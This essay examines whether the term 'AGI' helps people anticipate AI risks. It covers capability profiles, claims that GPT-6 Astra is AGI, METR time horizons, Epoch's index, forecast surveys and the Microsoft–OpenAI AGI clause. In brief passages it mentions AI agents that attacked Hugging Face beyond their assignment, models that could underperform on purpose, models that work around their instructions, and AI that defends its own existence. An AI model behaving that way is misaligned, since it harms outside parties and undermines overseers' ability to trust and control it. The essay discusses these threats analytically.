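The separate scores are much more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, and both models scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile because a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

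Even the profile doesn't measure the thresholds that matter for risk. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat. The tests also deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, which misuse may depend on, and physical skill, which self-sufficiency may depend on. This is a sensible way to compare a machine with an educated adult, but educated adults usually can't break into a power company's computers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a machine can.

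Some weaknesses in the profile may also matter less than they seem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and would fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They may well be right, but an attack that takes two days only requires the workaround to last that long.

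The paper itself provides some of the best evidence against the second premise. After defining AGI, it separately defines other "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it:

- Pandemic AI can design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
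- Recursive AI can do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input.
- Replacement AI does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

The list also includes superintelligence. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and other people who have long warned about AI risk, as well as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about current AI. They defined AGI unusually precisely but still needed other terms for the dangers.

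### The claim that AGI arrived in September 2026

In an interview earlier in 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman still spoke of AGI as something ahead. He thought the debate over text models was settled and that the technology was "going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters "I think we're there" on AGI, though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

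Jensen Huang of Nvidia then announced on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* suggests the announcement may be a sales pitch, and notes that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

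Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared Huang's post and welcomed the AGI era, but left open whether it had begun with Astra or the model before it, or would begin with the one after. A real threshold can be imprecise, so the vague date is not a serious fault in itself, but neither man said what would be different once the threshold was crossed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans, but it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

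Astra performed impressively on ARC-AGI-3, the latest edition of Chollet's test. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. With software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But the organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Marcus told reporters that Huang's announcement felt like a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He judges AGI by ten varied tasks that he chose with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of AGI, and Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two.

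*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much such a verdict depends on the definition. The paper tests a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against several kinds of definition. Only the definition based on task performance supports the claim. Google DeepMind's levels, the psychologists' tests and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency do not, and the economic definition needs evidence about jobs that nobody has yet supplied. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the paper doesn't assess Astra. Still, it shows that better evidence about a model won't settle the argument if people are measuring different things.

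The thresholds in the risk arguments allow clearer answers.

| Threshold | Does public evidence show that Astra has reached it? | What "AGI has arrived" tells a listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical hacking ability | Yes, according to OpenAI | Nothing about hacking |
| Fully automated AI research | No; people still direct the work | Misleading, if the listener thinks AGI includes this |
| Self-sufficiency | No; people still supply its chips and power | Misleading, if the listener imagines AI running civilisation |
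| Strategic awareness | Unsettled; existing tests measure only parts of it | Nothing about how the system makes plans |

OpenAI blocked the most advanced hacking functions in both versions it planned to offer. That precaution makes sense for a model with critical hacking ability, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Someone who knew only that AGI had arrived would not have known to block those functions. They might also have worried about self-sufficiency much too early, or waited for signs of self-sufficiency and concluded that nothing important had happened.

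The label also focuses attention on a single model. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a different, more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra helped check it, so the proof doesn't show what Astra can do alone. This matters for deciding whether Astra is AGI, but much less for assessing risk, because a company or an attacker can use several systems together, and Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency concerns a population of AI systems.

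### What defenders of the word get right

People who discuss advanced AI every day need a shorthand because they cannot list the relevant abilities in every sentence. More specific terms have a drawback too, because they often depend on a theory of how AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects continual learning to be decisive will define the threshold by learning, while someone else will define it by planning or research ability. A vaguer word lets them discuss the same future before they settle that disagreement.

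The term "AGI" has also helped people distinguish today's products from the systems that risk arguments are about. People who aren't worried about AI often think of it as a tool, while people who are worried tend to imagine something more like a new intelligent species. If both groups say "AI", the worried group can sound paranoid about a chatbot. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the term for this reason.

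This was a good reason to use the word when no company claimed to have AGI. It is weaker now that two prominent executives have applied the word to Astra, a product on sale. People who accept their claim and see civilisation running normally may decide that the warnings about AGI were wrong. But the warnings were about systems that could take power or survive without people, and nobody has shown that Astra can do either.

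Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at AISI, compares progress towards AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. The region has no exact edge, but it still makes sense to say that a car is heading there. The comparison works well while the destination is distant. Once the driver has reached San Jose, "the Bay Area" no longer helps with finding a particular house, and it would be odd to argue about whether the car had arrived without asking which house the driver wanted.

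Some definitions of AGI are still demanding enough to be useful. Sarma and colleagues include one that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Greenblatt introduced it in 2024, and the AI Futures Project later adopted it. Jaggedness causes few problems for this definition because even the system's weaker abilities must meet a very high standard. A system that met this definition could do AI research and break into computers about as well as the best people.

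By the time AI meets this definition, it will therefore have crossed several of the thresholds. If it matches top experts at all cognitive work, it has probably already passed the point where it can give dangerous help in any one field. But the definition gives no advance warning of these thresholds, and because it covers only cognitive work, meeting it doesn't show whether AI could keep its own power stations running.

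People also struggle to forecast such a broad milestone consistently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems a long time to adopt machines that are already better and cheaper at every task. Some of the difference is probably due to the wording of the survey questions.

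A deeper defence of the term is that general intelligence is a single real property. If so, finding out whether a system has it could be the easiest way to predict whether the system can automate research, even before anyone has tested it on research. People who think intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities will reject this. Even if general intelligence guarantees that a system can do research, a system without it might also be able to, much as Deep Blue won at chess without being generally intelligent.

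### Banning the word

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed term and asking the two sides to restate their disagreement without it. The dispute was at least partly about the world if they still disagree about something that was part of it, and probably verbal if they can find nothing left to disagree about. In an example Chalmers takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

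Several disagreements about AGI shrink under this test, including Hassabis's dispute with Goldfeder and colleagues over whether human intelligence is general. Without the word "general", both sides can accept that people could learn far more with unlimited resources than they can in practice. They may still disagree on the separate question of which goal is better for AI research.

The same test settles some arguments about dates. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capable system will first exist, while the economist is predicting when it will have spread through the economy.

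The dispute about Astra is partly about what "AGI" means. Huang and Marcus could agree on every published score and still disagree about whether the model is AGI. If they couldn't use the word, they would have to discuss how many of Marcus's ten tasks Astra can do, or how much of a professional's job a company could safely give it. They might still disagree, but a trial could show who was right.

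Other disagreements would remain in full without the word "AGI". Cotra and Lee already discuss self-sufficiency without relying on it, and their forecasts still differ by decades because they disagree about robots and chip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor would still disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether people could keep a far more capable system under control. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they share a definition. Language models drafted most of that review and its human authors checked it, but the finding fits the debate between Cotra and Lee.

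People can still describe every threshold in the risk arguments, including automated research, self-sufficiency and strategic awareness, without the word "AGI". Aguilera Briones thinks people must define AGI before they can judge whether it has arrived, but accepts that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label.

Chalmers's test doesn't measure attention, though, and the second premise is partly about attention. A minister who would ignore a list of technical thresholds may read a briefing that uses a familiar word. But the minister's response may depend on what they take the word to mean. In 2024 war games cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The second premise is therefore true only in a weak form. The term "AGI" can remind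 people that much more powerful AI may be coming, but it doesn't specify which threshold to prepare for.

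## What task-by-task and continuous measures show and leave out

If "AGI" doesn't tell people which threshold to prepare for, dropping it does harm only if its replacements are even less informative. The worry's third premise is that they are less informative because they leave out the capabilities that risk arguments depend on. Altman's exponential is the clearest case, but people also describe AI progress with lists of completed tasks, combined benchmark scores, economic statistics and forecasts. All of these can be accurate and still change slowly while the consequences change fast, partly because of simple arithmetic.

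### Smooth per step, abrupt per task

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a 100-step task in which any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of succeeding is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
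| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When an agent's chance of success on each step rises from 95% to 99.9%, it goes from useless to fairly dependable at 100-step jobs. Someone who tracked only the chance per step would see a rise of less than five percentage points and could fairly call it smooth.

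The agent goes from failing to succeeding at different times for tasks of different lengths. By the time it can do most 100-step tasks, it has been good at ten-step tasks for a while and still fails most 1,000-step ones. If we count how many tasks of many lengths it can do, the total might therefore grow steadily, even though the change was quick for each task. If one of the longer tasks was a serious cyberattack, succeeding at it would add one to the total, like any other task.

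Real mistakes aren't independent. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time, however reliable it is elsewhere. An agent can also notice its mistakes and correct them. If it gets 5% of steps wrong, but an added check lets it fix four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong. Its success rate on the 100-step task then rises from 0.6% to 37%, with no improvement in the model itself.

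### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic explains much of a debate among AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of arithmetic such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), where scores rose sharply. If useful abilities could appear this unpredictably, dangerous ones might too.

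Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method caused most of these jumps. Many of the tests counted an answer as right only if every character matched. If the answer to a sum has five digits, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it will get the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time.

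When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Using more questions, they found that small models sometimes got whole answers right, which shorter tests had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which was exact matching. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

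Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady improvement, so the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Later research supports neither extreme. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models scored no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) could partly predict such a point by giving small models extra training on a task, which helped them estimate how large a model would have to be to do the task without it.

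Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a model's score can be poor evidence of a jump inside the model. The consequences of using the model may still jump, because many tasks are useful only when they are complete. A bank transfer with four of its five digits correct still sends the wrong amount, and a program with one wrong character may not run. People call all three kinds of jump discontinuities, but a jump in consequences doesn't require either of the others.

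The research still helps forecasters, who can use the finer score to see improvement long before a model completes the whole task. But to predict when a model will be able to complete it, they also need to know how many steps the task has and how reliable the whole attempt must be, neither of which is included in the score.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to solve part of this problem by measuring the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Its first version, published in 2025, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds and the longest took many hours. METR timed skilled people on many of the tasks, estimated times for the rest, and then had AI models attempt them. For each model, it fitted a curve of roughly this form:

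chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

Using a 50% success rate makes the horizon easier to estimate, but few people who use AI care about exactly that level. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours. By the formula, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person four hours, but 99% of the time only at tasks that take less than ten minutes. A hospital might care about the ten-minute figure, while an attacker who can tolerate failure might care about 144-hour tasks, at which the model has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent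 attempts would give the attacker a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures extrapolate well beyond the tasks METR can test, but they show why no single horizon marks the point where AI becomes useful or dangerous.

METR's estimates have risen fast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of three or four minutes. GPT-5's was about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every seven months since 2019. In March it corrected an assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. AISI and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months.

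METR could report only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because it had too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably. Many of the thresholds in the risk arguments are probably above 16 hours, since taking over a company's research or building a chip factory takes months or years.

The horizon also varies by field. In 2025, METR found that models had far shorter horizons when operating a computer by looking at the screen than when writing software. A horizon of many hours in programming is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI could keep a power station running.

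### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI faced a different difficulty. Individual benchmarks don't last long, and Sarma and colleagues note that the leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test can no longer separate them. A chart based on one benchmark ends there. Epoch's Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into a single scale with a method that resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

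1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. It can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

Epoch's scale uses arbitrary units, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and no score represents human level. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. According to Epoch, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, so the year's progress was not very unusual on this measure.

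Over the same period, OpenAI's models reached both danger levels for hacking in its safety framework. In February 2026 the company treated a model as "High" for hacking for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named Astra its first "Critical" model. These are OpenAI's own judgements, and another evaluator might have chosen different dates. But the index's curve stayed close to its usual slope, with nothing to mark either date.

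The index summarises general ability and doesn't show which abilities improved, so a regulator couldn't fix this by declaring 167 the dangerous score. The next model to reach 167 might be better than Astra at mathematics but worse at hacking, and a company might train a model with a much lower score specifically to attack computers.

Neither the index nor the time horizon measures a system's aims, its strategic awareness, or what it has access to. Two models could score the same even if one did only what people asked and the other looked for ways around its instructions. Strategic awareness might lead a model to do badly on purpose. A model's score is also the same whether it is in a sealed test environment or has a company's passwords and a budget. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed considerable hacking skill, but no measure of skill could have shown that they would use it on a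 company outside their assignment.

Low scores can still be reassuring. If an AI fails at nearly every task that takes a person more than five minutes, it is unlikely to run a secret operation for months, whatever its aims. As scores rise, they become less reassuring, and people need direct evidence about particular dangers.

### Why economic growth is a poor warning

People who distrust benchmarks sometimes watch the economy instead. Nadella's test for AGI is 10% economic growth. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's widely used 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to very advanced AI, is also based on economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so people would presumably notice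 it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, objected to this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that for people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, the important date is the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce the risk. That point could come before economic growth speeds up. If so, growth of 10% or 19% would come too late to serve as a useful warning.

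This is plausible because GDP measures the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Suppose an AI company automates all its research and keeps the resulting systems for its own use. Its spending on chips and power stations adds to GDP, but the statistics don't measure how capable the systems have become. An AI that stole passwords or won influence over officials would add almost nothing to GDP and might lower it. Growth could also speed up without any loss of control over AI if safe, obedient robots made goods very cheap.

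Adoption figures have a similar gap. In Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, a panel of experts expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. We could learn something about jobs from either figure, but not whether one company had automated its research, because the researchers at a leading AI company are a tiny part of a workforce of more than 160 million.

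Kokotajlo's objection is most persuasive to people who think AI could gain power without broad adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend mainly on how organisations use it, so for them adoption is one of the best things to measure. Economic statistics are also useful for tracking gradual disempowerment, but they give poor early warning of takeover and misuse, which may require only one capable system and very few customers.

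### How the wording changes a forecast

Describing AI's abilities task by task can also affect how soon people expect it to match humans. The best evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts from people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Some forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do every occupation.

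Grace and colleagues derived the 50% dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, from three pairs of years and probabilities that each researcher gave. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so the dates aren't median answers.

The two dates should be close together, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Slow adoption, which Sarma and colleagues blame for the gap, can therefore explain it only if many respondents overlooked that instruction.

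Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and mention several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
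- Some people may have included physical work when they thought about jobs, but not when they thought about tasks.

The blogger Zvi adds in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job. All of these are guesses, but the possible effect of thinking about real jobs is especially relevant to task-by-task framing. A list of tasks leaves out much of what makes a job hard, such as deciding which task to do next and dealing with problems that aren't on the list.

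A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the definition fixed and varied only the form of the question. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated how likely it was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was probably still real, because both surveys combined the two forms of the question, and even the longer 2023 figure of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

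AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio gives the new dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

| Survey answers from | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates moved earlier, and the gap between them narrowed but is still longer than most careers. The figures also warrant some caution. About 10% of the almost 20,000 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

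Readers rarely see the two dates together. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, and it combined both questions into a single estimate to avoid this imbalance. A minister who has heard only 2042 might plan very differently from one who has heard only 2098, although both dates come from the same survey.

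In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. This should be easier than the milestone in AI Impacts' survey, which covers every task, including physical ones, yet the forecast date is eight years later. The two forecasts come from different groups and methods, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

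None of these milestones is a threshold that the risk arguments rely on. A commenter on AI Impacts' *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)* objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone had seen it do all tasks or all jobs. The objection may be too strong for an AI that wanted to survive, because such an AI would need machines to do a great deal of physical work, but it holds if the danger is an engineered pathogen.

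### Why two opposing camps needed a dividing line

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, is a useful test of whether people can discuss advanced AI with continuous measures alone. Both groups had thought hard about how misleading benchmarks can be.

They easily agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on all the benchmarks that companies were then using to present their best models, and perhaps on the third edition of Chollet's test. They also agreed that these scores might make little difference outside the tests. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris through an ordinary website. AI can do a task well on average and still occasionally make mistakes that no travel agent would, such as booking a flight to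 London instead.

The groups could therefore say very little about the future by naming a score. They needed a dividing line and chose strong AGI, which they also described as "humans in the cloud". They all thought AI would be a normal technology until companies built strong AGI, but not afterwards if that happened within the next decade.

Their reason is that, before strong AGI, people whose task is automated can usually move to another, and when AI automates one part of research, another part limits how fast the rest can go. But a system that adapts to new situations as well as the best humans could also move to the new task, and would probably do so faster and more cheaply. Adding this ability to a growing list of automated tasks would therefore take away the work that people could still move to after each earlier addition.

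The agreement has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The line is also blurred. One reader asked whether the world would still be normal if AI did 60 or 70% of AI research while people still supplied the new ideas. By the bottleneck formula, even AI that instantly did the work that takes up 70% of researchers' time would make research only about 3.3 times as fast, which is a big change, but people would still limit the pace.

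The statement gives the third premise some support, because people who know the measures well couldn't express their most important agreement without naming a level of ability at which things change. It gives less support to the word "AGI". The statement warns that people mean different things by "strong AGI" and that this has caused substantial confusion. It therefore had to define the term before using it, and "humans in the cloud" would have worked just as well.

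### Named milestones as replacements

People who give up "AGI" can replace it with named milestones like Toner's instead of a curve. The third premise is false of such milestones, though it is true of Altman's exponential, and of the index, the time horizon and GDP when people use them alone.

Named milestones can also produce forecasts that people can check. The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who disagrees can ask companies how much they still rely on their engineers, without first defining intelligence.

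Milestones also have limits, because someone has to choose them in advance and they will miss any danger that nobody thought of. A rising general score may be the only sign that such a danger is becoming more likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators at once and looking for breaks in trends as well as extrapolating them. They add that yearly assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrived in the late 2020s.

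They also suggest setting thresholds on continuous measures. Planners might revise their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The software test is fairly clear, though METR would need longer tasks to run it. The research test depends on what "substantially" means and on whether "half" refers to tasks or working time. Even so, both proposals still track progress continuously and, unlike Altman's description, include a point agreed beforehand at which somebody has to stop and reconsider.

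## "AGI" and "superintelligence" as triggers in contracts and government policy

Thresholds on continuous measures are still mostly proposals, but "AGI" has already been used as a trigger in a contract. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and for nearly seven years a commercial agreement between the two companies depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

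When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The arrangement fit OpenAI's charter, which promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and still let Microsoft profit from earlier products.

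The charter defined AGI by "most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a contract dispute. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. Fortune (2025) adds that this gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The companies' later announcement supports these accounts by stating that independent experts would "now" verify any declaration by OpenAI, which implies that no outsider had that role before.

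A more concrete test became public in December 2024, when The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim.

This number makes sense as a contract term, because Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems were able to earn enough to pay the early investors in full. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of chips. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertising beside a mediocre chatbot, while a system that could automate AI research might lose money for years. The wording Willison quotes also sets no time limit. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100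 billion in 20 years, and the two companies could have argued about whether it already had the required "ability".

In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a 27% stake, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI both said that they would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But Fortune reports that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that counted as AGI.

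The companies used a measurable limit for one part of the deal. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would have to stay within set amounts of computing power. Those amounts were much larger than what was then used to train leading models. Checking whether a model exceeds such a limit means adding up the computing power it used, whereas the panel would have had to decide what intelligence is.

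The panel would have prevented a self-serving declaration by OpenAI, but it would still have needed a definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, without saying what it was. Microsoft published the statement to reassure people that OpenAI's new funding and partners had not changed the terms.

The panel would also have had to assign an exact date to a gradual change. Researchers who agree about what a system can do may still date the arrival of AGI years apart. An exact date creates false sharpness, the impression that a gradual change happens at one recognisable moment, and the contract tied a large sum to that date. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, a verdict one month earlier would have saved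 OpenAI $500 million. The panel also could not have given early warning, because it would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the condition with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) confirmed that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

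OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, so Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) are inferring that the clause has ended. They are almost certainly right that the payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI. But the announcement doesn't cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel could in principle still matter for those until 2030.

| Version | What would show that AGI had arrived | Problem it addressed | Problem it left |
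| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A decision by OpenAI's board, according to press accounts | A commercial partner might otherwise control AGI | OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | The contract needed something more concrete | Profit is a poor measure of ability |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that a panel verified | Microsoft feared a premature declaration | Experts disagree about what AGI is |
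| April 2026 | Nothing; payments and licence run to fixed dates | Both companies wanted certainty | No advance in AI changes these terms |

Just over four months after the April agreement, Greg Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived. His remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed under the new terms, but a formal declaration of AGI under the 2025 terms could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars.

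The change gives some support to the worry about dropping "AGI", because the companies chose dates instead of a more specific capability. A date is precise but has no connection to what AI can do. The change probably did little harm to safety, because the terms the companies announced concerned money and access, and none required OpenAI to pause or to warn a government. The main loss was the clause's original purpose, since Microsoft's licence now covers any models and products OpenAI builds before 2033, however powerful they are.

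### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Microsoft had money at stake, so it had both a reason to demand clearer terms and the power to get them. OpenAI's charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Nobody had the same reason and power to get that promise clarified. The principles that replaced the charter in 2026 omit the promise, and OpenAI has not replaced it with a more specific condition.

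The promise would have been hard to apply even if it had survived. OpenAI would have had to judge whether a rival took safety seriously enough, was ahead, and was close enough to AGI. OpenAI would also have lost the most by deciding that the rival met these conditions.

The term "AGI" in OpenAI's charter would have left it unclear in autumn 2026 whether the company should help Anthropic. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for faster AI research. A reader could have concluded that Anthropic was close to AGI and that OpenAI should help it. But Brockman thought AGI had arrived with OpenAI's own model, in which case no rival had got there first. Someone with a stricter definition could have said that neither company was close.

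A promise of this kind could still work without "AGI" if it specified the danger it was meant to prevent, a race late in development that left no time for safety. The closest capability threshold is automated AI research, since a company that reached it might pull ahead quickly. OpenAI could promise to stop competing once outside evaluators found that a rival had automated most of its research and had adequate safeguards. "Most" and "adequate" would need definitions, but OpenAI would no longer be the only judge. The threshold would also have to come well before full automation, because the companies would need time to work out how one should help the other.

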